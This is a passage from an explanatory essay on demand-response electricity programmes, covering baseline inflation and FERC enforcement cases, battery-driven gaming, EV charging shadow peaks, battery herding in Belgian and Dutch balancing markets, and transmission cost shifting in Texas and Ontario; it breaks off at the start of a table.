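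The real rewards were also stepped, so a higher baseline paid only if it took the household past a threshold. An average household used 5.4 kWh in a three-hour event. Without really cutting its use, it needed a baseline of 6 kWh to show a 10% reduction. The extra 0.6 kWh on five evenings would cost 45 cents and earn C$1. To fake a 50% reduction, it would have to double its use on all five evenings, which would cost C$4.05 and earn C$3. The steps therefore favour small exaggerations, especially by households that are already close to a threshold. A household that really cut its use by 26% could reach the 30% step by adding less than 0.3 kWh an evening, which would cost about 21 cents and earn another C$1.

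The number of days a customer must inflate depends on the baseline formula. Wang and Tang list the weekday rules of three American grid operators. PJM, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic region, averages the highest four of the last five days. New York's operator averages the highest five of the last ten, and California's averages all ten. A customer in New York therefore needs to inflate only five of the ten days to raise its baseline in full. Using the highest days protects a customer who was away for part of the period, but it also makes inflating the baseline cheaper.

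Wang and Tang also prove a general result for a customer who plans ahead and gets less benefit from each further unit of electricity. Its best plan is to use at least as much on ordinary days as it would without the programme, and no more than it otherwise would on event days. It cuts its use on an event day only if its baseline is above a threshold. Below that, it would have to give up too much electricity before earning anything, so it uses the same amount as it would without the programme.

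### What a battery changes

The calculation so far assumes that the customer wastes the extra electricity. A household with a flat tariff could avoid the waste by running its dishwasher at six instead of nine on ordinary days, but someone would have to remember to do it. A battery can shift the household's demand automatically by charging during the hours that count towards the baseline and powering the house later in the evening. The only electricity wasted is then what is lost in charging and discharging.

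If the battery returns 90% of what it takes in, storing one kilowatt-hour wastes a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, which costs 1.5 cents. The figures in the table are based on the normal Canadian reward and an assumed two evening events a month.

| For each kilowatt-hour added to the baseline | Wasted electricity | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| Cost on one ordinary evening | 15 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Cost on five evenings before a known event | 75 cents | 7.5 cents |
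| Cost on 19 ordinary evenings in a month | C$2.85 | 28.5 cents |
| Reward from two events | C$2.22 | C$2.22 |
| Inflation pays if there is at least one event per | 7.4 ordinary evenings | 74 ordinary evenings |

A battery that adds 9 kWh to the household's consumption every ordinary evening would earn about C$17 a month if the utility paid in proportion to the reduction. On the evening of an event, the battery only has to stop charging. The household can cook, wash and heat as usual, and the meter will show a reduction of 9 kWh.

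These figures leave out battery wear and assume a flat retail price. If electricity cost 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the evening than later at night, charging in the evening would cost at least that much more, and inflating the baseline would be much less attractive. A battery can also help the grid by supplying the house during an event. But the formula pays for the fake reduction as well as the real one, so a program that minimises the household's total bill will produce both.

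### When customers learn of an event

Customers who get advance notice know which days will count. The Canadian utility gave 21 hours' notice, so customers learned of a 5 pm event at 8 pm the day before, just as that evening's baseline hours ended. Bailey and colleagues chose 21 hours so that the notice would not come before those hours ended.

With 24 hours' notice, the household would have known at 5 pm that its electricity use that evening would count towards the baseline for an event the next day. An extra kilowatt-hour would have cost 15 cents and earned 22 cents, a fifth of C$1.11. Without that notice, and with two evening events a month, the expected earnings are about 12 cents, less than the cost. Three hours' more notice would therefore have made wasting electricity profitable.

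A baseline is easiest to inflate when its measurement begins after customers have received notice to cut their electricity use. The grid operator PJM used such a baseline, which led to an investigation of a baseball stadium.

### Enerwise and the Baltimore stadium

Enerwise signed up large electricity users and sold their promised reductions to PJM. One customer was the Maryland Stadium Authority, which owns the Camden Yards baseball stadium. PJM allowed several baseline methods, including one that compared a customer's use during an event with its use in the two hours before. Some customers received two hours' notice, so their baseline period started when the notice arrived.

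FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes the case. FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, oversees wholesale electricity markets in the United States. Stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them in May 2009 to "turn on everything" they could before an event. Before a one-hour test that August, they switched on the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment, then turned them off 15 minutes before the test began. They also increased the stadium's electricity use before three real emergencies in 2010. On 24 September, just after PJM had announced an emergency that would start two hours later, witnesses saw the lights come on at Camden Yards, although the Orioles weren't playing there.

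PJM found out before it settled the payments for 2010 and refused to use the two-hour baseline. The stadium still met its commitment under another method, and neither it nor Enerwise earned anything from the lights. In the 2009 test, Enerwise's customers in the area had exceeded their combined commitment by more than the inflated amount, so the lights had brought in no extra money. The $20,726 that Enerwise repaid came from promising the output of a backup generator that the stadium could not reliably run alongside its other one. Enerwise also paid a $780,000 penalty and agreed to spend $500,000 on meters and automatic controls. It accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

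### The paper mills in Maine

Baseline inflation earned far more money at a paper mill in Rumford, Maine. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes how Richard Silkman, the managing member of the consultancy Competitive Energy Services (CES), brought the mill into a programme run by ISO New England, the regional grid operator. The mill used about 95 MW and had its own 110 MW generator, so it usually bought little from the grid.

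The programme measured a new customer's baseline over its first five business days. It then updated the baseline daily, excluding any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut electricity use. The lowest offer allowed, $50 per megawatt-hour, was almost always below the market price, so a customer who offered that price every day could keep its original baseline indefinitely.

On Silkman's advice, the mill ran its generator at a lower level from 7 am to 6 pm on five days in July 2007. During those hours, it drew 30 to 45 MW from the grid, compared with 5 to 10 MW in the evening. The extra power cost about $120,000, which Silkman told the mill's managers they could earn back within a week. The mill then resumed normal generation and offered a reduction on almost every working day until early February 2008. It received credit for a large cut each time, without changing its operations.

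ISO New England paid $36,193 for the first day, 31 July. Its payments totalled $3.34 million. The mill received $2.84 million of that, nearly 24 times what it had spent on the extra power. Each of the five inflated days counted towards well over a hundred later payments, so in the inflation condition *m* was above 100 and *n* was 5. FERC (2012) referred to "phantom load reductions" when it ordered CES to answer the allegations.

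Silkman argued that no rule specified how customers should run their generators during the baseline period. He said the mill's purchases varied so much that it had no "normal" baseline, and he blamed the problem on the fixed minimum offer, which stopped the baseline from adjusting. He also pointed out that ISO New England had the meter data and, after a generator failure in November 2007, had told the mill to return to its July baseline.

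FERC rejected this defence. It found that cutting the generator's output only in those hours, at a cost of $120,000, had no legitimate purpose. ISO New England did not know how the mill had set its July baseline when it recommended returning to that baseline. CES had also registered the mill as able to cut its use by up to 20 MW, although Silkman expected no reduction. But Silkman was right that the programme had a serious flaw. ISO New England told customers in January 2008 that several had learned to profit from the flaw. The next month it changed how it set the minimum offer, which rose from $50 to $121 within days. Some offers would then fail, which would allow baselines to adjust.

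FERC also accused Lincoln Paper and Tissue of fraud in the same programme. Lincoln filed for bankruptcy in September 2015. In April 2016, a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss FERC's case and transferred it to Maine, but the two sides settled before trial. Lincoln neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

| Party | Civil penalty | Repayment | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford Paper | $10,000,000 | $2,836,419 | March 2013 |
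| Enerwise | $780,000 | $20,726 | June 2013 |
| Lincoln Paper | $5,000,000 | $379,016 | June 2016 |
| CES | $708,159 | $166,841 | November 2020 |
| Richard Silkman | $600,000 | none | November 2020 |

The last two penalties were much smaller than those FERC had first sought. It had ordered Silkman to pay $1.25 million, and its staff had recommended a $7.5 million penalty for CES (FERC, 2013).

People planned and carried out the Enerwise and Rumford schemes. A consultant spotted the flaw in New England's rules and explained it to the mill's managers, partly by email, and staff in Baltimore switched on the floodlights at an empty ballpark by hand. These cases are evidence of a strong incentive, but they do not establish that software would find the strategy unaided, though it can in simulation. Wang and Tang wrote an algorithm that chooses each day's electricity use to maximise a customer's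 payoff, and used it to illustrate baseline manipulation. They gave the algorithm the payment formula from the start, whereas a program in a real home might have to learn it. Inflation by a home battery would also be harder to notice than stadium floodlights.

### Hiding the formula

The Canadian utility kept its baseline formula secret to prevent participants from inflating their baselines. Bailey and colleagues compared participants' energy use on ordinary days with that of households that had never been in a programme, and found no sign that events affected behaviour on other days. Secrecy may have helped, but most participants barely responded to the rewards, so they were unlikely to plan a week ahead to inflate a baseline.

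Keeping the baseline formula secret costs the utility little money, but customers can't check whether it has paid them correctly. Secrecy is also hard to maintain in a large market. PJM and ISO New England publish their formulas in manuals because firms need to know what they are selling.

A program that learns could probably work out the baseline formula. The Canadian app showed households their rewards two or three days after each event. With these and the meter data, a program could test likely formulas, such as a five-day or ten-day average, and discard those that predicted the wrong reward. One household had only about three events a month, and each stepped reward revealed little. But a company running the same program in 1,000 homes would see about 3,000 results a month. Even without the exact formula, it could raise ordinary use in half the homes and see whether their rewards went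 up.

### Asking customers for their own baseline

*Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017) proposes that customers report their own baselines. When an event comes, the programme calls on only some customers and rewards them for using less than they reported. To discourage exaggeration, the others pay a penalty if they use less than they reported.

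Suppose a customer exaggerates by one kilowatt-hour. If the programme calls it, which happens with probability *α*, it gains *p*. If not, it must either pay the penalty or use an unwanted kilowatt-hour at the retail price, *w*. The penalty is at least as high as *w*, so using the electricity is no more expensive. Exaggeration therefore does not pay if

*α* × *p* ≤ (1 − *α*) × *w*, or *α* ≤ *w* / (*p* + *w*)

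This is the limit in Muthirayan and colleagues' theorem. The reward must also be high enough to persuade every customer the programme calls to give up their optional use. Under these conditions, customers report honestly, those who are not called behave normally, and nobody pays a penalty. In a fuller version, customers also report how much they value their electricity, so the programme can favour those who least mind cutting back.

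At the Canadian reward and a retail price of 15 cents, the programme could call at most 12% of its customers for each event, so it would have to recruit about 840 households to get reductions from 100. Each household would also have to predict its own use. In *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism*, Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019) accept that people may tire of making these predictions or not know what they will use, but expect home energy software to do it for them.

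The same software could weaken the scheme if it controls a battery. The 2017 proof assumes that extra electricity has no value to the customer, but a battery can store it. Meeting an exaggerated report then costs 1.5 cents instead of 15, and the limit on *α* falls to about 1.3%. The programme would need about 7,500 households to get reductions from 100 of them. A higher penalty would not help, because a customer who charges a battery up to the reported amount never pays it. The proof also assumes that customers don't cooperate, which may not hold if one company's software writes the reports for thousands of homes.

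### Calling customers at random

Random selection can also reduce inflation when the baseline is an average of past use. It is better to choose customers at random than days. Random days would be hard to predict, but utilities need reductions on particular days, when demand is high or power is scarce. Software can forecast many of those days, and the weather may be enough to go on, but it can't forecast which homes the utility will pick at random.

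Random selection works by reducing *m*. In the battery example, inflation stops being profitable if each household has fewer than one evening event for every 74 ordinary evenings, or roughly one every three and a half months. With two evening events a month, each household has one for every 9.5 ordinary evenings, so the utility would need about eight times as many households to get the same demand reduction. A program can't learn to predict a truly random draw, but inflation stays profitable unless events are rare enough for each household, and cheaper storage means they must be rarer still.

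*Limiting gaming opportunities on incentive-based demand response programs* (Vuelvas, Ruiz and Gruosso, 2018) combines a random draw with self-reported baselines. Customers who are not called pay for the amount they reported or the amount they used, whichever is higher. Even so, their reports become fully honest only as the chance of being called approaches zero. In the paper's model, the value of extra electricity falls gradually, so the first bit of unneeded use is worth almost what it costs, and a small exaggeration is nearly free. In the 2017 model, extra electricity becomes worthless as soon as customers pass their normal use, which is why honest reporting is possible at a higher chance of being called. Real households are probably closer to the 2018 model, since a slightly warmer room is usually worth something.

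### Using a control group

The utility can instead estimate the baseline from similar customers who have no event that day. This accounts for the weather and needs less historical data. Muthirayan and colleagues' 2019 paper notes that this method requires extra participants and meters, and that customers still have an incentive to inflate their baselines. For example, if the utility matches households by their past use, a household that inflates its use will be compared with heavier users.

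Random assignment avoids this because a household's past use no longer affects its baseline. It works well for measuring the average response of a large group, as in the Canadian experiment, but less well for paying individual households. If everyone's baseline is the control group's average, a small flat earns money without cutting its use, while a large family gets nothing for a real cut. Adjusting the baseline for each home's usual use would bring back the reason to inflate it. A company whose program runs homes in both groups could also raise the control group's use during an event, so the utility would have to keep the groups separate.

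### Charging for actual use

A utility can avoid this problem by raising the price during events and charging for what the meter records. In the Canadian example, a price of C$1.26 per kilowatt-hour gives customers the same incentive to save as a retail price of 15 cents plus a reward of C$1.11. Even a program that learns well then gains nothing by using more electricity on ordinary days.

The main cost is to households that do not respond. An average household using 5.4 kWh would pay about C$6 more for each event, or C$18 a month with three events. The utility could give everyone a fixed monthly credit of C$18 without weakening the incentive, as long as the credit did not depend on their recent use. It could also let each customer buy a set amount of event-time electricity at the ordinary price, then charge the higher price for any use above that amount and pay the customer the same price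 for any use below it. The utility would have to base that amount on records from before customers knew about the offer. If it used their first five days in the programme, they could inflate the amount as the Rumford mill did.

Muthirayan and colleagues' 2019 paper gives two objections to changing prices in this way: the metering and communication equipment costs more, and customers may not respond. The second objection is much weaker for homes with automatic devices, which responded strongly to critical-hour prices in the thermostat trial in the southern United States.

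## Many devices answering one price at the same time

Charging for metered use removes the reason to inflate a baseline, but it doesn't stop thousands of devices from responding to the same price at once. If electricity gets cheaper at 10 pm, a car charger that waits until then is responding as the tariff's designers intended. It isn't gaming the tariff, because it really does use less power in the expensive hours. But if every charger on a street switches on at 10 pm, together they can overload the equipment that serves the street.

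In a synchronised response, each device reacts to the price as the designer intended, but harm results because many devices react together. This often creates a shadow peak, a new peak that forms when many devices move their use to the same cheap hours. Texan customers who follow the same peak forecast can create new peaks in a similar way. There is no loophole to close and no one to fine, so the remedies differ from those for an inflated baseline.

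### Sizing a street's transformer

The last transformer on the line often serves fewer than a dozen homes. Differences between customers even out across the millions in a state, but a planner can't rely on that with ten homes. A home without an electric car might draw between 0.5 and 5 kW over a day, and a home charger adds another 5 to 12 kW.

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, start from a sizing formula that Boiteux and Stasi developed in 1964:

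*q_T* = Σ (*q̄ᵢ* + *λKᵢσᵢ*)

Here *q_T* is the capacity the transformer needs, and the sum runs over the homes it serves. *q̄ᵢ* is home *i*'s average demand at busy times, *σᵢ* measures how far its demand swings around that average, and *λ* is the planner's safety margin. *Kᵢ* measures how much home *i*'s surges coincide with those of its neighbours. It is 1 if all the homes surge together and close to 0 if their ups and downs cancel out.

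Suppose ten homes each have a 7 kW charger, and each car needs four hours of charging between 10 pm and 6 am. Each charger runs for half the night, so it draws 3.5 kW on average. Its draw is always 3.5 kW above or below that average, so *σᵢ* is also 3.5 kW. The table leaves out the homes' other electricity use and sets *λ* to 1. In the first column, each car independently starts at 10 pm or 2 am with equal probability. In the last column, a scheduler puts five cars in each half of the night.

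| | Coin toss | All start at 10 pm | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average demand of ten homes | 35 kW | 35 kW | 35 kW |
| *Kᵢ* | 0.32 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin for surges | 11 kW | 35 kW | 0 kW |
| Capacity needed | 46 kW | 70 kW | 35 kW |

The cars receive the same 280 kWh in each case. The coin-toss figure is not very safe, because seven or more cars would land in the same half about one night in three. Doubling *λ* would raise the figure to 57 kW, still well below the 70 kW that ten cars draw when they start together. In this example, the cheap period causes harm only through *Kᵢ*, because it changes neither the average nor the size of each home's swings.

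### The Alberta experiment

Bailey and colleagues tested whether a real price has this effect, using 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada. They worked with the utility FortisAlberta and Optiwatt, which makes a charging app. The owners paid the same electricity price at all hours. In July 2023, after three months of monitoring, the researchers randomly divided the cars into three groups and followed them until mid-December.

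Owners of 70 cars earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10 am and 2 pm or between 10 pm and 6 am, a discount of about 19%. Owners of another 70 earned the same reward at any hour, but Optiwatt chose when to charge, as long as the car was ready by the owner's departure time. These owners could press a button to charge immediately, but they then lost that day's reward. The remaining 62 cars were a control group with no reward.

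Electric cars are still too sparse in the area for ten to share a real transformer, so the researchers simulated transformers, nearly all with ten cars from the same group. They added the ordinary electricity use of ten typical homes and each day drew a random capacity between 12 and 24 kW, which left room for one to three cars to charge at once. Optiwatt's software accounted for these limits when scheduling the managed cars. The researchers recorded a violation, measured in kilowatt-hours, whenever charging exceeded the transformer's remaining capacity.

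The off-peak reward moved charging as intended, raising it by 54% in the cheap hours and cutting it by almost half in the rest. The table shows the average violation per hour before the rewards began and the level that the estimated effects imply afterwards.

| Average violation per hour | Expensive hours, before | Expensive hours, after | Cheap hours, before | Cheap hours, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
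| Off-peak reward | 1.10 kWh | 0.33 kWh | 0.72 kWh | 1.68 kWh |
| Managed charging | 1.09 kWh | 0.37 kWh | 0.74 kWh | 0.59 kWh |

With the off-peak reward, violations in the cheap hours more than doubled, reaching about one and a half times the earlier level in the expensive hours. The paper's introduction gives earlier peak periods as the baseline for this doubling, but its estimates show a 133% rise over earlier off-peak hours. Managed charging reduced violations in the expensive hours by about as much, without increasing them in the cheap hours.

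Each period covers 12 hours a day, so the off-peak reward increased the daily total of violations by only about 10%. It mostly moved the overload from the evening to after 10 pm and made it sharper. The height of the peak matters more for sizing equipment. The highest demand on a transformer was on average 24% higher with the off-peak reward than in the control group, and 17% lower with managed charging. These two figures don't depend on the capacities the researchers chose, which were deliberately low.

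A transformer can carry up to twice its rated load for a short time, so a violation does not mean a power cut, but frequent overloading wears the transformer out sooner. Real neighbours may have more similar routines than ten randomly grouped drivers. When the researchers grouped similar drivers together, violations could become more frequent, but the off-peak reward made about the same difference. The reward was small compared with real tariffs. In Ontario, the gap between the highest and lowest prices can reach 22 cents, so the shadow peak there could be larger.

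The evidence from the managed group is weaker because 20 of its 70 cars left the experiment, compared with 9 in the off-peak group and 3 in the control group. Software problems explain some of these departures. Tesla did not support outside apps for most of the experiment, and its system locked accounts after repeated attempts to connect. Optiwatt had to connect more often to manage a car than to monitor one. Nine managed Teslas dropped out because their owners didn't reset their passwords in both systems. Without those nine, 18% of managed cars and 13% of off-peak cars left, a difference that could be due to chance.

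Owners who liked the programme might have been more likely to reset their passwords, though. The researchers therefore recalculated the results as if every car that left had gone back to charging like a control car. This reduced the estimated benefit of managed charging in the expensive hours by about a seventh. Owners who stayed overrode only 44 of 5,743 managed sessions.

### When few people join

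The Alberta drivers had all volunteered for a charging study. For *If you build it, they may not come*, Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026) instead started with nearly all of one Californian electricity supplier's customers who were known to own an electric car and lived in a single-family home without solar panels. They randomly assigned 12,174 households to different offers, including managed charging with a monthly payment of $0 to $40.

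Only 1.0% of households joined managed charging when offered no payment, and 4.6% joined when offered $40 a month, about 15% of a typical electricity bill. Those who joined could choose unmanaged charging whenever they plugged in and still collect the money, and about a fifth never used managed charging. The offers had no meaningful effect on electricity use across all the households that received them. All these households already paid time-of-use prices, and an offer to widen the gap between cheap and expensive hours also had no detectable effect, since only 3% to 4% accepted it.

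If enrolled cars are scattered at random, then at 4.6% enrolment about 62% of transformers that serve ten electric cars would have no managed car. A scheduler can't stagger the charging of cars it doesn't control. The Californian software also wasn't designed to protect transformers, since it scheduled charging by price, carbon emissions and the owner's departure time.

The two experiments are compatible. The Alberta experiment is evidence that central scheduling works for people who accept it, and the California experiment is evidence that few people will sign up when a utility emails them. Among the Californians who did join, managed charging seems to have reduced electricity use between midnight and 4 am, though the estimate comes from few households and is imprecise. A shadow peak would occur in those hours because the cheapest hours on the supplier's electric-car tariff begin at midnight.

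### Random start delays

A manufacturer can build a random delay into a charger without asking each owner to join a programme. Since June 2022, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 have required such a delay in most new home and workplace chargers sold in Great Britain. By default, a charger waits a random time of up to ten minutes before it responds to a scheduled start or a price change. The charger must also allow that limit to be raised remotely to 30 minutes. The owner can cancel the delay.

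The delay protects the national grid from a sudden jump in demand. A million 7 kW chargers draw 7,000 MW, and if they all switched on at exactly 10 pm, power stations would have only seconds to respond. If they switched on evenly over ten minutes, demand would rise by 700 MW a minute. Over 30 minutes, it would rise by about 233 MW a minute, which power stations could match much more easily.

The delay does almost nothing to reduce the load on the street. By 10:10 pm all ten cars in the earlier example are charging, and together they draw 70 kW for most of the next four hours. If each charge lasts *d* hours and the longest delay is *W* hours, all the cars charge at once for at least *d* − *W* hours.

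Even a random delay of up to four hours, the longest that lets every car finish by 6 am, does not lower the peak, because all ten cars still charge together at around 2 am, for about 45 minutes on average. Using a coin toss to start each car at either 10 pm or 2 am lowers the average peak to about 44 kW, because the first group finishes before the second starts.

### Batteries that follow the imbalance price

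Cheap hours on a household tariff start at a fixed time, so planners know when to expect the shadow peak, the surge in demand as many devices switch on together. Some batteries instead follow a price that changes every minute, which makes the timing of their response harder to predict.

Supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment. In Belgium and the Netherlands, firms that buy and sell power submit schedules in advance and settle any deviation at an imbalance price, calculated for each quarter-hour. When the grid is short of power, the price is usually high, and a firm that supplies more than it planned earns money. The grid operators publish price information during the quarter-hour so that firms can help correct the imbalance. TenneT's *Balancing markets*, a guide from the Dutch operator, calls this passive balancing.

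Having many devices respond to one price has worked well in Belgium. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) describes how greenhouses with their own generators began following the price in 2012 and provided up to 200 MW of support. The reserve power that Elia, the Belgian grid operator, keeps under contract has stayed stable, although wind and solar capacity was 4.5 times as high in 2024 as in 2012.

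Batteries respond to price changes quickly and all at once. Suppose the grid is 100 MW short and the price jumps. If 300 MW of batteries start discharging, the shortage becomes a surplus of 200 MW. The price then falls, the batteries stop, and the shortage returns. These swings can cancel out over a quarter-hour, so they barely show up in the firms' bills, but the grid operator still has to pay for reserves to counter them.

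*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) simulates many batteries responding to the same price, using Belgian data from 2023. Each battery charged or discharged at full power whenever the latest price crossed a threshold. With 200 MW of such batteries, balancing costs fell by about 12.5%. With 450 MW or more, costs were higher than with no batteries. The minute-by-minute imbalance grew as the researchers added batteries, while the quarter-hour average hardly changed.

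The simulated batteries ignored their own effect on the price, and the model left out reserves shared with neighbouring countries, so 450 MW is not a precise limit. But the real Dutch grid also shows evidence of overshooting. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators* (van Rooij, 2025) studies Zonneplan, a company that uses customers' home batteries for passive balancing. As this strategy spread suddenly, the Dutch grid swung between shortage and surplus in more quarter-hours. Zonneplan's revenue from the strategy had been falling since August 2024, partly because of these swings but mainly because charging the batteries cost more. *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, a proposal to amend the Dutch grid rules, describes swings large enough to affect the frequency of the whole European grid.

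Dutch rules already reduce the reward for overshooting. If TenneT has to correct both a shortage and a surplus in one quarter-hour, it can apply two prices, a high one for firms with too little power and a low one for firms with too much. According to Doucet (2023), this is meant to limit passive balancing. The amendment would go further by limiting how fast units may change their output when they follow the price. TenneT is also trying to attract batteries into its formal reserve market, where they follow its instructions. In van Rooij's simulations, Zonneplan would have earned more in that market.

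Elia has concentrated on the price itself. Its *"Real-time price" design note II* (2025) explains that the Belgian price can jump when the imbalance passes 25 MW in either direction, so a small change on the grid can set off a large response. Elia considered one formula that smooths the jump and another that averages reserve prices by the volume used, and planned to propose any change in 2026. It also tested publishing a price forecast in late 2024. Tolstrup and colleagues report that Elia is considering limits on how quickly batteries can change their output.

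A sudden jump in price can also encourage gaming. Elia warns that a fast battery could worsen the imbalance early in a quarter-hour to push up the price, then reverse and profit from correcting the imbalance. *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms* (Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues, 2025) shows that such strategies are possible under both the Belgian and the Dutch rules. A smoother formula may discourage them, but it is unlikely to stop devices from responding in sync. Bruninx and colleagues tested both of Elia's candidate formulas. The averaging formula had the lowest costs from 300 MW upwards, but costs followed much the same pattern with all three formulas.

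Competition may not solve the problem in time either. In the simulation, each battery earned less as others joined, but following the price was still profitable at 450 MW and above, so owners would have a reason to keep adding batteries even after doing so had begun to raise the cost of balancing the grid.

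## Who pays when some customers avoid a charge

Batteries that overshoot add to the cost of running a grid. Customers who avoid a peak charge leave that cost mostly unchanged, so someone else has to pay what they save.

### Avoided and shifted costs

When a customer changes its behaviour and pays less, the saving has two parts:

saving on the bill = avoided cost + shifted cost

An avoided cost is one that nobody has to pay, such as the fuel a power station did not burn. A shifted cost still exists, and the company collects it from other customers. When a Texan customer cuts one kilowatt at all four peaks, the 2.5 cents saved on wholesale electricity is an avoided cost. The $67 saved in transmission charges is a shifted cost, at least in the first year, because the lines and the debt on them are still there.

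Costs can shift between customers without anyone acting improperly. A family that buys a more efficient fridge reduces the fuel burned to generate its electricity. If it pays for the network by the kilowatt-hour, it also contributes a few dollars less to the network's fixed costs, and its neighbours cover the difference.

### How far the rate rises

The Public Utility Commission of Texas, in its *Proposal for Publication of Amendments* (2026), defines a transmission company's rate as its approved cost divided by the grid's demand at the coincident peaks. The existing rule does the same with four peaks. Let *C* be the cost, *B* the demand that customers would pay for if nobody avoided the peaks, and *s* the share of it that disappears. Then

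rate without avoidance = *C* / *B*

rate with avoidance = *C* / (*B* × (1 − *s*)) = rate without avoidance × 1 / (1 − *s*)

For the 2023 charge, Texas recovered about $5.6 billion from 83.6 GW of peak demand (a gigawatt, or GW, is 1,000 MW). If customers avoided 3.5 GW, peak demand would have been 87.1 GW without the avoidance, so the avoided share *s* is 4.0%. Everyone else's rate is then about 4.2% higher, rising from roughly $64.30 to $67 per kilowatt, and the customers who still pay the charge pay an extra $225 million a year in total. The percentage increase depends only on *s*, so it would be the same if the lines cost twice as much.

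The rate rises faster as *s* grows. Losing 10% of demand raises it by 11%, losing 30% raises it by 43%, and losing half doubles it. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled a case close to 30%. They estimated that the Texas grid would need $2.7 billion a year of new transmission to serve 371 announced data-centre projects, totalling 38.9 GW by 2030. If the data centres pay according to their peak demand, they cover about 30% of that cost, and a typical household pays an extra 0.520 cents per kilowatt-hour. If their demand doesn't count at the peaks, the lines and wholesale prices are the same but the household pays an extra 0.747 cents, close to the 0.743 cents obtained by dividing 0.520 by 0.70.

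For a household that uses 1,100 kWh a month, the difference is about $2.50 a month. In the same model, data centres cost that household more by pushing up wholesale prices, by 1.12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and no way of dividing transmission costs would change that. (The model uses a synthetic network and assumes that companies build everything they have announced, which is unlikely.)

The extra cost takes time to reach households. NRG, which owns electricity retailers and power stations in Texas, describes three steps in its comments to the commission. The state first divides the total among utilities by peak demand. Each investor-owned utility then divides its part among classes of customer, again by peak demand. Finally, it charges large customers by their use at the peaks and households by the kilowatt-hour. When a steelworks avoids the peaks, the other large customers in its class and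 the customers of other utilities pay first. Households served by the same utility pay more once it updates the class shares, which it usually does about every four years.

### Households in Texas

In 2026, three electricity retailers, Base Power, Octopus Energy and Tesla's retail company, calculated that a fairer division, moving from 4CP to 12CP, would save a residential customer in the competitive parts of the state $16.73 a year. The retailers, which filed jointly as Retail Electric Providers for Affordable, Innovative Rates, are interested parties. Their filing also asks the commission to let retailers earn peak savings on behalf of households, which would help them sell home batteries and the tariffs that go with them.

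Their figure agrees with the commission staff's draft report, which supplied their main input. In the staff's regression, 12CP lowers the residential share of transmission costs by 3.14 percentage points, from about 46.3% to 43.1%. NRG puts the state's transmission costs at $5.4 billion for 2025, and investor-owned utilities carry a little over 70% of that, or about $3.8 billion. Residential customers' saving would be 3.14% of this amount, $119 million, or nearly $17 for each of the 7.1 million meters in those utilities' areas. Some of the meters belong to businesses, so the saving per home may be a few dollars higher.

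The staff also found that each extra peak raises the share paid by large customers by about 0.42 points. Eight extra peaks would raise it by 3.3 points, which is consistent with that rate. This increase suggests that large customers do not adapt to every set of intervals, although the retailers cite it as proof that they do. The choice of months also matters. By the retailers' own estimate, a version with six peaks would cost a household $4.82 more than 4CP, despite having two more peaks.

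Based on the same figures, an average household pays about $250 a year for transmission. If avoidance makes up 4% of that, it costs the household about $10. Moving to 12CP would therefore save households more than ending all peak avoidance would. 12CP lowers their share because it also counts mild months, when homes use much less air conditioning and many factories use as much power as ever.

Several filings compare residential customers' share of electricity use with their share of transmission costs. In the staff's 2024 data, those shares were 34.5% and 46.7%. Most of this 12-point gap exists because homes use a lot of power on hot afternoons, not because of cost shifting. If the missing 3.5 GW came back, the residential share of the cost would fall only to about 45%.

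NRG makes a similar comparison for CenterPoint, the utility that serves Houston. In 2023, households used 32% of the electricity and carried 49% of the cost, while the largest customers used 31% and carried 18%. A factory that runs at a constant rate would get much the same discount without trying to avoid the charge. On a grid whose average demand is 60% of its peak, as is roughly true of Texas, a constant load that uses 31% of the energy accounts for about 19% of the peak. The retailers' filing gives better evidence of a growing shift. CenterPoint's residential gap widened from 12.6 points in 2018 to 16 points in 2023, while large customers were cutting more, but other changes in how homes and factories use power could explain part of the increase.

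### Ontario's larger shift

Ontario has moved far more money this way. Its "global adjustment" charge covers the difference between what the province has promised to pay power stations and what they earn in the market, plus the cost of conservation programmes. Since 2011, under the Industrial Conservation Initiative, large customers have paid this charge according to their share of demand during the year's five peak hours. Households and small businesses pay it by the kilowatt-hour. The province first limited the scheme to customers with demand above 5 MW, but later opened it to those above 1 MW and to some manufacturers above 500 kW.

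The province's market monitor, the Market Surveillance Panel, estimated in *The Industrial Conservation Initiative* (2018) that the scheme shifted C$1.2 billion in costs onto households and small businesses in 2017, nearly four times as much as in 2011. It estimated that this raised their electricity costs by 10%. The total shifted since 2011 was close to C$5 billion.

That is several times the Texas figure, partly because the charge pays for power stations as well as lines. The monitor's estimate also covers more than avoidance, because it compares the scheme with charging everyone by the kilowatt-hour. It therefore includes the discount that a factory with constant demand receives without changing its electricity use.

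In 2021, the province moved most of the above-market cost of its wind, solar and bioenergy contracts from electricity bills to taxpayers. This left less cost for large customers to shift to others, although their charges still depend on their demand during the five peaks. Ontario also had plenty of spare generating capacity at the time of the monitor's analysis and now expects to need more, so reducing peak demand probably avoids more real cost than it did in 2017. The 2018 estimate is therefore a poor guide to the size of the shift today.

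### When higher rates bring in more avoiders

Besides 12CP, the three Texan retailers want the commission to charge them for their customers' use at the peaks, so that a retailer with many home batteries could cut its bill. They say this would return more than $250 a year per residential customer. The average household pays about that much for transmission. One home with a battery could save that amount, but not every home could, because customers would still have to pay for the lines and the rate on the remaining demand would rise.

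A higher rate then makes avoidance worthwhile for more customers. Suppose 100 customers each use 1 MW at the peak and together owe $6 million, or $60,000 each. Ten of them find it cheaper to shut down during the peak than to pay. The table shows what happens next.

| | Customers still paying | Rate per megawatt | Customers who now leave |
|---|---|---|---|
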